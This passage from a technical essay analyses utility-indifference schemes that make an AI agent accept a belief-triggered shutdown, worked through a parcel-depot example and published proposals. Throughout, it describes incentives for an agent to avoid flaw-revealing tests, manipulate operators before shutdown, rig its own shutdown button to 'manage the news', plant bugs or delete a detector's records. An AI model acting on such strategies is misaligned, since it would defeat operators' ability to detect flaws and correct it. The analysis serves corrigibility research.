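The other repair is to use a counterfactual value. When the trigger fires, the agent uses the evidence it now has to compute the utility it could have expected under U_N if it had simply carried on. This doesn't require a real chance of the switch failing, but the designers must specify what "simply carried on" means, including whether the operators in that imagined case react to the positive test.

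### Conditional compensation

The construction in *Corrigibility* takes a different route and compares the cases where someone presses the button with the cases where nobody does. In the two-action model from earlier, *a*₁ is the agent's first action, *o* is what it then observes, and *a*₂ is its second action. Soares and colleagues define

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o \notin \text{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o \in \text{Press}\end{cases}$$

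and choose *f* so that the agent expects the same in both cases after any given first action:

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid O\in\text{Press};a_1]$$

The first part of the compensation term is a bonus that removes the incentive to prevent the press, and the second is a penalty that removes the incentive to cause it. A longer task, with many actions and observations, needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

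After a press, *f* adds the same amount to every possible second action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The designers can therefore work out the second action from U_S alone and then compute *f*. This keeps the definition from being circular, even though *f* depends on the second action, which depends on U, which contains *f*. Theorem 3 also follows from *f* having no effect on the choice: an agent that observes a press chooses its second action exactly as an agent with only U_S would.

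For Theorem 4, write

$$v_N(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]$$

If nobody presses the button, the agent expects *v*_N by definition. If somebody does, it expects the average of U_S, plus *f*. The U_S terms cancel, leaving *v*_N. The agent's expected utility is therefore *v*_N whatever the probability of a press, so it always chooses its first action to maximize *v*_N. It won't accept a lower *v*_N merely to change that probability.

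Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Before the observation, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent continues to maximise U_N.

This works well for the depot's button, which the operators press with probability 10% whether or not there is a bug. Given that nobody presses it, leaving the button alone is worth 105 and jamming it is worth 103, so the agent leaves it alone, as the designers wanted.

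A belief trigger is different because the agent can learn something when it doesn't fire. If the agent runs the certain test and the trigger doesn't fire, there is no bug, and the log will show 100. So *f* = 100 − 20 = 80, shutdown counts as 100, and testing is worth 100 whatever the result. If the agent doesn't test, the trigger can't fire, so the agent learns nothing from that, and the day is worth 105. The agent will give up as many as 5 parcels to avoid the test.

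That is less than the 13 parcels it would have given up without compensation. Conditional compensation covers the 80-parcel difference between shutdown and an ordinary honest day, which at a 10% chance comes to 8 parcels. It doesn't cover the extra parcels that the bug would have added to the log. With a bug that makes the log show 1,050 parcels, the agent would give up 103 parcels to avoid the test without compensation, and 95 with it. As the inflation grows, the compensation therefore offsets a smaller share of the agent's incentive to avoid the test.

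The agent behaves as though testing would remove the bug, and the bonus parcels with it. If the bug instead makes the log show only 10, the same reasoning makes the agent eager to test, and it would give up as many as 9 parcels to do so (100 against 91). This is a mild case of managing the news, a fault that Soares and colleagues found in their own construction.

### History-based compensation

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compute the compensation later, from what has actually happened by then. They consider an agent that maximises a reward R up to time *t* and a different reward R′ afterwards. At the switch it gets a one-off "corrective reward":

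$$C(h) = V^*(R,h) - V(R',\pi_A,h)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, V* is the R the agent could expect given *h* if it pursued R as well as possible from then on, and the last term is the R′ it expects from its own policy π_A.

Such an agent acts optimally for R before the switch and optimally for R′ after it (their Theorem 17). After the switch, the agent has already received C and cannot change it, so it only has R′ left to maximize. Before the switch, the agent expects R′ plus V* minus the R′ it will expect at the switch. On average, the R′ it will expect at the switch equals the R′ it expects now, so the two R′ terms cancel. The remaining V* is the R it would get by following its present plan until the switch and then pursuing R perfectly, so its best plan is to pursue R from the start.

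One example is a robot at a concert. At the door, its job is to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are old enough, and judging a guest's age by looks gives the right answer two times in three. A human checks 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake the human finds and 1 each time it asks for identification itself. At the bar it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. If the robot maximises the total reward, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Its expected total is then 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for going by looks. If it switches from the door reward to the bar reward and receives the corrective reward at the switch, that correction cancels any gain from giving out extra wristbands. The robot then gives wristbands only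 to guests who look old enough, and still serves anyone who has one.

The theorem covers a switch at a fixed time, but the same cancellation works when a belief triggers the switch. Let *h* be the history when the trigger fires. The compensation is V*(U_N, *h*) minus what the agent expects from U_S, so the agent values being triggered at exactly V*(U_N, *h*). Before then, it values any plan by the U_N it would get by following the plan and then continuing to pursue U_N, as if there were no trigger.

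In the depot example, after a positive result from the certain test, the agent expects 150 from carrying on. Compensation of 130 brings the value of shutdown up to 150, so testing is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105, the same as not testing. The fixed payment gives the same result here. But if half the belts break, the value of shutdown falls to 75, and testing and not testing are both worth 52.5.

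Noisy tests come out even as well. After an alarm from the spot check, the agent is 50% confident of the bug, so carrying on would be worth 125 and the compensation is 105. After silence, carrying on is worth about 100.6. The average is

$$0.18 \times 125 + 0.82 \times 100.6 = 105$$

to within rounding. This is conservation of expected evidence again, applied to the number of parcels instead of to the probability of a bug. It also holds part of the way through an investigation. After one alarm from the weak check, the agent's credence is 31% and it expects about 115.4 parcels. Running the certain test at that point is worth 0.692 × 100 + 0.308 × 150, which is 115.4 too. The uncompensated agent would have paid about 40 parcels to stop there.

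The table gives the expected utility of each choice under each scheme. The "cautious check" never gives a false alarm and catches one bug in ten.

| What the agent runs | Trigger fires | No compensation | Fixed 150 | Conditional | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Cautious check | 1% | 103.7 | 105 | 104.5 | 105 |
| Certain test | 10% | 92 | 105 | 100 | 105 |
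| Spot check | 18% | 86.1 | 109.5 | 100.6 | 105 |
| Check that fires most often | 20% | 84 | 110 | 100 | 105 |

Only the history-based column has the same value for every test. Once the agent has chosen a test, the conditional form gives it the same expected value whether or not the trigger fires, but different tests can still have different values. The history-based form leaves a difference between firing and not firing (150 against 100 for the certain test). For a belief trigger, equality between tests is the useful kind, because the agent influences the trigger by choosing what to test.

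History-based compensation also restores Good's theorem, because the agent now evaluates information as a U_N maximiser whose utility function never changes. The uncompensated agent skipped the inspection, which would also have found 5 parcels' worth of jams in the sorting belts. With history-based compensation, the agent values inspecting at 110 and skipping at 105, so it inspects.

Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the compensation has to be computed from the agent's own probabilities, even if its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the designers instead use their own estimate and assume that the bug makes the log show 120, while the agent expects 150. Shutdown then counts as 120, testing is worth 102, and the agent will give up 3 parcels to stay ignorant. The compensation can be large, since it is only a number in the agent's utility function and the designers don't have to provide anything.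 For a bug that makes the log show 1,050, it is 1,030. But the utility at stake must be bounded, because an unbounded expectation would leave the formula without a value.

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, notes that the same difference between two expected values can compensate for a forced change of behaviour as well as a change of reward. For some learning systems the compensation is zero. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so the estimate doesn't change if operators force the system to stop. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions lower its estimate of the situations that lead up to them. Armstrong and O'Rourke correct this by adding back the difference in value between the action the system would have taken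 and the one the operators forced on it, scaled by the learning rate and the discount on future reward. Arbital cautions that these systems are easy to interrupt because of "a particular kind of blindness", in that Q-learning has no way to represent being interrupted. An agent that can investigate its own design probably won't have that blindness.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a 2020 proposal by Holtman that also adds a term to cancel the expected effect of a goal update.

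### Learning values through indifference

A belief trigger might lead the agent to accept a corrected goal instead of shutting down. Armstrong had already extended indifference to that case in a 2014 post, *Proper value learning through indifference*.

The post begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity. Someone wants the donor to give to Oxfam instead, which the donor considers a tenth as valuable. If the other person gives £9 to the malaria charity, the donor loses nothing by switching, because the donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the malaria charity. Armstrong proposes to compensate an agent for a change of goal in the same way, but with utility instead of money.

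His first formula failed. It paid the agent the difference between what its old goal *v* would get if it kept that goal and what *v* would get if it switched to a new goal *w*. Suppose *w* is just *v* minus 10. The agent's behaviour would be the same under either goal, so the difference is zero and it gets no payment, but it ends up 10 worse off and resists the change. With *v* plus 10 it would be desperate to change. The corrected formula subtracts the expected value of the new goal instead:

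$$U = v + \text{past constants} \;\longrightarrow\; U = w + \mathbb{E}(v \mid v\to v) - \mathbb{E}(w \mid v\to w) + \text{past constants}$$

Here *v* → *w* means that the change goes through, and *v* → *v* means that it doesn't. Armstrong suggests keeping *v* → *v* possible with a random process that blocks the change with probability 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Suppose the depot's trigger changes the agent's goal from "parcels in the log" to "parcels actually sorted". After a positive test, the agent would have got 150 under the old goal and expects 100 under the new one, so it receives a constant of 50 and then maximises sorted parcels. As before, it expects 105 whether or not it tests.

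The formula also deals with the "cake or death" agent that avoided asking its programmer a question because it knew the answer would be "cake". For that agent, asking was worth 1 and not asking was worth 1.5. The formula subtracts the 1 and adds the 1.5, so asking is also worth 1.5. Armstrong credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with persuading him that the method solves the hardest version of this problem, but was unsure whether the order of the agent's updates matters when one piece of information, such as the depot's positive test, bears on both facts and values.

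Each change adds its own constant, so people can correct the agent more than once. No change raises or lowers the agent's expected U, which Armstrong suggests could be seen as the defining property of the approach.

He works through three cases. An agent about to change from *v* to *w* is indifferent between actions that affect only *w*. If it might change to either of two goals, it doesn't care which. And if it can gain some *v* now or more *v* later, it waits for the larger amount, even when it knows its goal will change before then and it will never collect that amount.

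In the last case the agent plans as though nothing will interrupt it. Suppose the depot agent must run the certain test at noon, and can log 10 extra parcels in the morning or 11 in the afternoon. There is a 10% chance that it will be shut down by the afternoon, so waiting yields only 9.9 parcels on average, but the compensated agent waits. Armstrong accepts this in the 2015 paper as something indifference requires. For the same reason, the agent won't give up anything to preserve its ability to shut down later, which Soares and colleagues prove for their own version as Theorem 6. This poor planning is a smaller problem with a belief trigger than with a button, because an agent can be sure that someone is about to press a button, but if it were sure that it was about to become convinced of a flaw, it would be convinced already. If its credence in the flaw is 10% and the trigger fires at 50%,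 the chance of firing is at most 20%.

A commenter on the 2014 post objected that an agent built this way would let a saboteur change its goal as readily as it would let its programmers. The reply was that the agent is indifferent only to changes made through the process its designers specified, such as certain conversations with certain people, and resists all others. The design therefore depends heavily on that specification. As acknowledged in the post, an agent with a stupid rule for changing its goals will change them stupidly. A belief trigger has the same weakness, since the compensation doesn't ensure that 50% is a sensible threshold.

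Making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown doesn't make it indifferent to other agents' shutdowns. Armstrong's 2019 post *Indifference*, whose formalism he developed with Henrik Åslund, describes two self-driving cars training for a race on a track that sometimes ices over. When a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely and compensates it, so that it won't learn to avoid ice. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice, because slowing its rival makes the race easier to win. Two competing depot agents with belief triggers could similarly plant evidence of flaws for each other to find. The post's remedy is to compensate every agent for every change of goal, including changes to other agents' goals, so that a car gains nothing by forcing its rival onto the ice. This requires each agent to work out what all the others would do under their various goals, and a commenter pointed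 out that a new agent joining later could disrupt the arrangement.

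## Why a compensated agent does not look for the flaw

With history-based compensation, the depot agent expects 105 logged parcels whether or not it runs the certain test, as long as the test itself doesn't lower the count. If the test lowers the count by one, the agent expects 104 from running it, so it skips the test and goes to work.

### What the agent will pay to know

Until the trigger fires, the corrective reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke designed makes the agent judge every plan by the U_N it would get by carrying on. The most it will pay for a test is therefore

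$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_N\mid e,a]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_N\mid a]$$

where *e* is a possible result and *a* an available action. Neither U_S nor the threshold appears in the formula, so an agent with no trigger at all would pay the same. In the depot the amount is zero, because working all day is best by U_N with or without the bug.

The test may still be worth a lot to the operators. Suppose they bill customers from the log, and the bug makes it count half the parcels twice. When customers find out, the refunds and lost business cost the operators the equivalent of 160 sorted parcels. A full day with the bug is then worth −60 to them, and shutdown is worth 20. (These figures make 50% a sensible threshold, because at that credence the expected value of a full day to the operators is also 20.) Without the test they expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−60) = 84, and with it 0.9 × 100 + 0.1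 × 20 = 92. The test is therefore worth 8 parcels to them and nothing to the agent. If the refunds and lost business cost the equivalent of 400 parcels instead of 160, the test would be worth 32 to the operators and still nothing to the agent.

The agent does have a reason to look for flaws that lower U_N. Suppose, leaving aside the double counting, that a sensor is broken with probability 10%, that a broken sensor misses 40 parcels a day, and that replacing it takes as long as sorting 5 parcels. An agent that ignores the sensor expects 96 parcels, and one that replaces it to be safe expects 95. An agent that checks first expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 95 = 99.5, so it will give up as many as 3.5 parcels to check. This holds even if finding a broken sensor triggers shutdown, because the compensation credits the agent with the 95 parcels it would have logged after the repair.

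The agent might also look for a bug in order to exploit it. Say the double counting adds 50 parcels to the log, but only if the agent sends everything over a slower belt that handles 90 parcels a day. Without a test, the agent uses the fast belt and logs 100. With the test it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 140 = 104, so it will give up as many as 4 parcels to run the test. This helps the designers, because a positive result fires the trigger before the agent can use the slow belt. But the slow belt becomes the better choice once the agent's credence passes 20%. An agent that reaches 31% and would lose too many parcels by testing further will exploit the suspected bug all day without setting off the trigger.

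Otherwise, the agent finds designer-only flaws by accident, for example while inspecting the sorting belts for jams. If a quicker inspection would find the same jams but miss the bug, the agent chooses that one.

Compensation does make the agent easier to supervise. If the operators require the one-parcel test every morning, an uncompensated agent would give up as many as 14 parcels to avoid it, while a compensated agent would give up only 1.

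### Alice and Bob

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints online material accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses how hard it is to build an agent that lets people switch it between two utility functions. According to the post, rescaling the functions once to make them equally attractive fails, as fixed compensation does, because the agent's options change.

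A commenter answered with an example in which the payment adjusts when the switch happens. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral at that moment, he gets an extra £10. The calculation uses the traffic at the time of the press, so a delay on the way gives him no reason to want the button pressed. The rule can be in Bob's contract from the start, or an actuary can work out the payment afterwards, so the button doesn't have to calculate anything.

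Bob has no reason to interfere with the button, but he won't prepare for Alice to press it either. Suppose a route that passes close to both places would add one minute to his walk. He won't take it, and he wouldn't even if it added only a second. This is true even if Alice is almost certain to press the button and the detour would then save him a quarter of an hour, because his compensation covers the quarter of an hour but not the added minute.

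The commenter considers the narrow problem of switching goals fully solved, which is reasonable as long as Alice does the pressing. A belief trigger is more like a version in which Bob has no radio and must stop at a phone box for a minute to ask whether Alice still wants him at the bridge. Stopping loses him £1 whatever she answers, because if she no longer wants him there, his pay rises only to what he would have earned by continuing to the bridge from the phone box. He therefore walks past without calling.

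### Value of information and control in causal diagrams

The example involves two incentives, one to influence the switch and one to find out whether it is due. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines both using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The agent controls the decision nodes and maximises the sum of the utility nodes, and structure nodes represent everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

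A variable X has value of information if adding an arrow from X to the decision would raise the highest expected utility the agent can reach. X cannot be an effect of the decision, since the arrow would then close a loop. A graph allows X to have value of information only if X provides information, beyond what the agent already observes, about a utility that the decision can affect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The best recommendation depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't observe, so a step count from a fitness tracker is useful. Once the system has the step count, an estimate of walking distance calculated only from that count adds no information.

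In the depot, arrows run to the log from both the bug and the agent's decision about how to work, so the graph allows the bug to have value of information. That value is zero only because of the particular numbers. For some other flaws, the graph itself rules out any value. Suppose a fault in the label printer sends parcels to the wrong towns without changing the count. No path leads from the fault to the log, so knowing about it cannot help an agent that maximises logged parcels.

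The other concept is an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable X if it can use its decision to influence X and thereby raise its utility. Such an incentive is possible whenever the graph has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make those opinions more extreme. The path is removed if the system is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions.

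Formally, X has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{observations}]$$

for some decision *d*. Here U with the subscript X_d is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it has under *d* and nothing else about the decision changed. The definition covers a single decision, so to apply it to the depot we have to fix what the agent does after choosing a test. Let X be the agent's credence in the bug once it has finished testing. The uncompensated agent doesn't test and expects 105. If its credence changed as the certain test would change it, it would expect 92, so it has an incentive to control its own credence. With history-based compensation both figures are 105, and the incentive disappears.

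Compensation therefore removes the control incentive and leaves the value of information the same as it was under U_N. This is enough for a shutdown button, because a person looks for the flaw, whereas a belief trigger requires the agent to look for it.

### Vigilance

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse what can go wrong even when a person is looking. In their model the agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then decides whether to obey. They call the person vigilant if

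$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{pa}^H]<\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid \text{pa}^H]\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;H=0$$

U is the person's own utility, pa^H is what the person can observe, S = 0 means the agent shuts down, and H = 0 means the person requests shutdown. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever, as far as they can tell, letting the agent continue would be worse. They may also request it when there is no need.

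An indifferent agent has no incentive to keep people vigilant. Carey and Everitt note that the agent need not make sure people give the right instruction, or preserve equipment that is useful only during a shutdown. They do prove that indifference leads to obedient and beneficial behaviour under certain conditions, but these include the person staying vigilant.

Carey and Everitt's counterexample is an agent that can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request shutdown. The operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and without manipulation always asks for what they want. A manipulated operator may fail to request a shutdown they want, and then loses 4 units of utility. Manipulation raises the agent's normal reward, so the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, lower than the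 zero they would have received if the agent had shut down at once. Carey and Everitt analyse conditional compensation, but an agent with history-based compensation also pursues U_N until the switch, so it too will manipulate the operator if that raises U_N.

With a belief trigger, the agent's own evidence replaces the person's observations, and the definition of vigilance becomes too easy to satisfy. At a credence of 10%, a full day is worth 84 to the operators and shutdown is worth 20, so a trigger that doesn't fire counts as vigilant. If the agent never tests, the trigger can stay vigilant in this sense for a year even though the bug is there throughout. Vigilance depends on whether the request was right given the available evidence, not on whether there should have been more evidence. Carey and Everitt point out that a person with very little information can stay vigilant by always requesting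 shutdown, and that with more information they can do so less often. The designers of a belief trigger also need the agent to gather evidence whenever doing so benefits the operators on balance.

### A bonus for reporting flaws

Designers could encourage detection by adding a bonus to the agent's utility, on top of the compensation, whenever the trigger fires, but this would also reward false alarms. A bonus of 80 would make the certain test worth 8 to the agent, the same as it is worth to the operators. The check that fires most often would be worth 16 to the agent because it fires twice as often as the certain test, even though half its alarms are false.

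A smaller bonus doesn't help. Suppose running the certain test reduces the agent's utility by *c*, running the unreliable check that fires most often reduces it by *d*, and the bonus is *b*. The agent gains 0.1*b* − *c* from the test and 0.2*b* − *d* from the check. It runs the test at all only if *b* is above 10*c*, and prefers the test to the check only if *b* is below 10(*d* − *c*). Both conditions can hold only if the unreliable check reduces utility by more than twice as much as the certain test, which would be an odd assumption.

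The operators could reward the agent only for bugs that they confirm afterwards. A false alarm would then earn no reward, but the agent would lose nothing by it, because it is compensated for the needless shutdown. The check that fires most often never misses a bug, so it is worth as much to the agent as the certain test. To make the agent prefer the certain test, the operators also have to penalize false alarms. The table shows how many parcels each test is worth to the agent, assuming that running the test loses none.

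| What the agent runs | No bonus | 80 per firing | 80 per confirmed bug | 80 per confirmed bug, −80 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious check | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Certain test | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Spot check | 0 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Check that fires most often | 0 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The last column also shows each test's value to the operators. They gain 80 from a shutdown when the bug is there (20 instead of −60) and lose 80 when it isn't (20 instead of 100), so the bonus and the fine together give the agent the same stake in the trigger as the operators have. If the fine were only 20, the check that fires most often would be worth 6 to the agent but still nothing to the operators.

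So the designers must know how much harm a flaw does, and if they know that, they could perhaps have written it into U_N. Carey and Everitt face a similar circularity when they consider making vigilance a constraint on the agent. The constraint has to refer to the person's true utility function, and an agent that had that function would hardly need instructions. The bonus is less demanding because it only requires an estimate of the harm from each flaw on a list. A depot might well be able to estimate the harm from double counting without being able to rule it out, but it can't do this for a flaw nobody has thought of.

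The bonus also gives the agent a reason to influence the operators' inspection after the trigger fires, when it should only be shutting down. The compensation is fixed by then, but the bonus depends on what the operators find. Like a high shutdown payoff, the bonus also rewards planting a bug.

### A separate detector

Another option is to have a different system look for the flaw. Carey and Everitt suggest several aids to vigilance that fit here, including AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and interpretability tools that examine a system's internal workings for signs of lying. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because their theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

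Compensation makes a separate detector easier to use, because the agent no longer loses anything when the detector fires. But the agent won't give up anything to help the detector either. If the detector needs yesterday's records and deleting them would free enough memory to sort one more parcel, the agent deletes them.

The compensation covers only what the agent loses when its own trigger fires. Suppose the detector alerts the operators to the double counting and they repair the log without telling the agent. The log then shows 100 parcels instead of 150, and the agent receives no compensation because it never came to believe in the bug. It expects 100 parcels with the detector in place and 105 without, so it would give up as many as 5 to keep the detector out. The operators would have to compensate it for repairs as well as for shutdown.

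The detector's findings also have to reach the agent, and if reading a report takes time, the agent has as little reason to read it as Bob has to stop at the phone box. Designers could force the agent to read the report, or let the report cause the shutdown directly. The second option replaces the belief trigger with a shutdown button pressed by a program, and the detector then needs its own reason to look carefully.

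### Paying for accuracy

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to get honest forecasts from people with a stake in the decisions their forecasts inform. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters according to their forecast and the outcome, so that they maximise their expected payment by reporting their real credence. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows how such rules fail when the forecaster cares what people do with the forecast. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, depending on the forecast. The forecaster has ties to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

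Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the expert's stake and then pay for accuracy. If the expert reports **p** and outcome *i* occurs, the payment is

$$C(\mathbf{p},i)=\underbrace{G(\mathbf{p})-G^*(\mathbf{p})\cdot\mathbf{p}+G^*_i(\mathbf{p})}_{\text{proper scoring rule}}-\underbrace{b_{i,\pi(\mathbf{p})}}_{\text{expert's stake}}$$

G is a convex function, G* is its slope (a subgradient, where G has a kink), π(**p**) is the decision that follows from the report, and *b* is what the expert gains from that decision under that outcome. This stake cancels, leaving an ordinary scoring rule. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

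One such rule pays the expert according to how much more they value the decision they would have liked best than the one they got. This is close to utility indifference and has a similar weakness. Honesty is never worse than lying, but over wide ranges of belief it is no better, because the rule's function G is linear there. With a strictly convex G, the expert does strictly better by being honest.

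A strictly convex G also gives the agent a reason to investigate. A test can raise or lower the agent's credence but leaves its expected value unchanged, and the average of a strictly convex function rises when its input spreads out. Suppose the depot agent's final credence in the bug is *q*, and it earns *k*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) if the bug is there and *k*(1 − *q*²) if it isn't. It expects 0.91*k* without testing and *k* with the certain test, so the test is worth 0.09*k* to it. If *k* is 89, that is 8 parcels, the same as the test's value to the operators. The agent also values the spot check at about 3 parcels, although the check is worth nothing to the operators. Boutilier notes that an inaccurate report hurts the decision-maker only if it changes the decision, so the rule should be strictest near the point where the decision changes. The bonus and fine of 80 are an extreme case of this, because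 their G is flat up to a credence of 50% and then rises in a straight line.

Some of the scheme's assumptions suit a machine better than a human expert. The decision-maker must know the expert's stake. If estimates of that stake may be off by up to δ, the expert can gain up to 2δ by misreporting. The depot's designers wrote U_N themselves, and history-based compensation uses the agent's own expectations, so the error can be small for this agent. Human experts may also refuse to take part unless the payment is generous, but designers can build the scoring rule into the agent.

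The largest difference is that Boutilier's expert may report something other than what it believes. A belief trigger depends directly on the agent's credence, so an ideal agent has no report to falsify, and rewarding honesty accomplishes nothing. Rewarding accuracy still helps, because it gives the agent a reason to look for the flaw. For a real system whose designers can learn its credence only by asking, rewarding honesty and rewarding accuracy would both matter.

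The rule also requires somebody to observe the outcome. Everyone in town finds out whether it rained, regardless of where the mayor held the ceremony. In the depot, someone has to check whether the bug was there, even on days when the trigger didn't fire. If the operators checked every day, the agent's own test would add little. They could instead count parcels by hand on one day in twenty, chosen at random, and multiply the payment by twenty. The bonus and fine require a check only after the trigger fires.

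Boutilier's expert cannot affect the outcome, but an agent that is able to plant a bug can get the full score by planting one.

Someone can check whether the log counts parcels twice by counting the parcels by hand. If the flaw is that U_N leaves out something the designers care about, the agent can only find out by asking them, and they may not know until something has gone wrong. The agent's score then depends on what they say, so the agent gains by predicting their answer, or by steering them towards the answer it predicted.

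## How the agent can exploit the compensation term

A compensated agent has no reason to avoid the test, but it may have one to manipulate the compensation. It could arrange for the trigger to fire when things are going badly, ruin the shutdown and let the compensation term make up for the damage, or inflate the estimate of what it gives up by shutting down.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues show the problem of timing with a coin. By U_N the agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and it cannot affect the toss. It can just watch, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Under conditional compensation, a press is worth whatever the agent expects when nobody presses. Watching is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so

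$$\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press; arm}] = 1\times 10 + 0\times 0 = 10$$

and a press counts as 10 too. The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but tails now always brings a press, and the agent's payment for a press depends only on what happens after heads.

The philosopher David Lewis used the phrase "managing the news" in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it. Soares and colleagues see the same fault here, because the agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad luck prevented that bad luck.

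The good outcome can be as improbable as you like. Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, describes an agent that buys a lottery ticket and builds a device to press the button unless the ticket wins. If nobody presses the button, the ticket has won, so the agent behaves as if it had an "infinite improbability drive". An agent that cannot reach its own button might again do damage so that people press it, this time after every disappointment. And if people tend to shut the agent down after events that are good news under U_N, the agent has a reason to change those people, because each such press removes a good outcome from the no-press cases that determine its compensation.

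Arbital finds the same fault in a design that has no compensation term and weights U_N at 75% and U_S at 25%, regardless of how likely the button is to be pressed. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, this agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of a hit were 25%.

### How far a belief trigger limits this

The arm works because it can guarantee that the button is pressed. But an agent whose trigger is its own belief that it has a flaw can't make itself believe that at will.

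Take the same coin, and add a flaw that doesn't affect the payoff, with the usual prior of 10% and threshold of 50%. Before the toss, the agent adopts the plan of testing for the flaw only after tails, and the designers base the conditional compensation on that plan. Even the check that fires most often sets off the trigger only 20% of the time. The trigger therefore fires with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the plan is worth

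$$10\times\frac{0.5}{1-0.1}\approx 5.56$$

With the certain test it is worth 5.26. Neither is close to the 10 that the arm achieves with a button.

More generally, the trigger cannot fire with a total probability above 20%, so an agent that assumes it won't fire can treat any other event as at most 1.25 times as likely as it is. An agent with a 1% chance of winning a lottery could act as if the chance were 1.25%. It could use the check that fires most often for this only once, because the flaw is ruled out if that check doesn't fire. The limit weakens as the threshold approaches the prior. The coin plan is worth 6.67 with a threshold of 20% and 8.57 with a threshold of 12%.

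Even small gains can distort when the agent looks for flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance each morning that half the belts are broken, so the depot agent expects 105 logged parcels on a good morning and 52.5 on a bad one, or 78.75 on average. Under conditional compensation, running the certain test every morning is worth 75, while waiting for bad mornings and then running the check that fires most often is worth 80.6. The agent would therefore look for the bug only on bad mornings, and would use the check with the most false alarms.

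This assumes the agent updates its beliefs properly. If it could set its credence to 50% after tails, the plan would be worth 10 again. An agent that remembers faking an alarm won't be convinced by it, so it would have to fake the alarm and then erase its memory of doing so. Planting a real bug after tails would also work.

### Compensation at the moment of switching

History-based compensation removes the incentive. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent expects nothing from continuing, so a press is worth nothing and the gamble is worth 5 with or without the arm. In the depot, every plan for when to test is worth 78.75. Soares and colleagues had suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem but left the details to later work.

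Commenters on Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* tried to break this defence. One proposed that an agent indifferent to dying should buy a lottery ticket and kill itself if it loses. Armstrong replied that his method equates dying with surviving only in worlds that share a history, and in those worlds the ticket has already lost. The commenter then had the agent close its eyes and ears while a helper played the lottery and tried to kill it after a loss, so that the agent would observe the same thing either way. But Armstrong's method groups worlds by what has happened, whether or not the agent has seen it, and the commenter conceded.

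A belief trigger depends on what the agent has seen, so we need to reconsider the blindfold. Suppose a helper runs the check only on bad mornings, and the agent doesn't know how the morning went. When it hears the alarm, it can infer that the belts are broken and lower its estimate of what it would have logged. By conservation of expected evidence, a blindfold doesn't help.

The comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, another of Armstrong's posts, contain a similar dispute with a numerical example. An agent builds a helper and goes to sleep. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material, 5.5 on average, and makes one paperclip from each. If it receives 5 units or fewer, it presses the button that changes the agent's goal. When it doesn't press, it makes 8 paperclips on average, so if a press also counts as 8, the plan is worth 8. Armstrong explained that a press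 should instead count as the number of paperclips that would be made if the press failed to change the agent's goal. That number is 3 on average, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, the same as leaving the button alone.

### Stratified indifference

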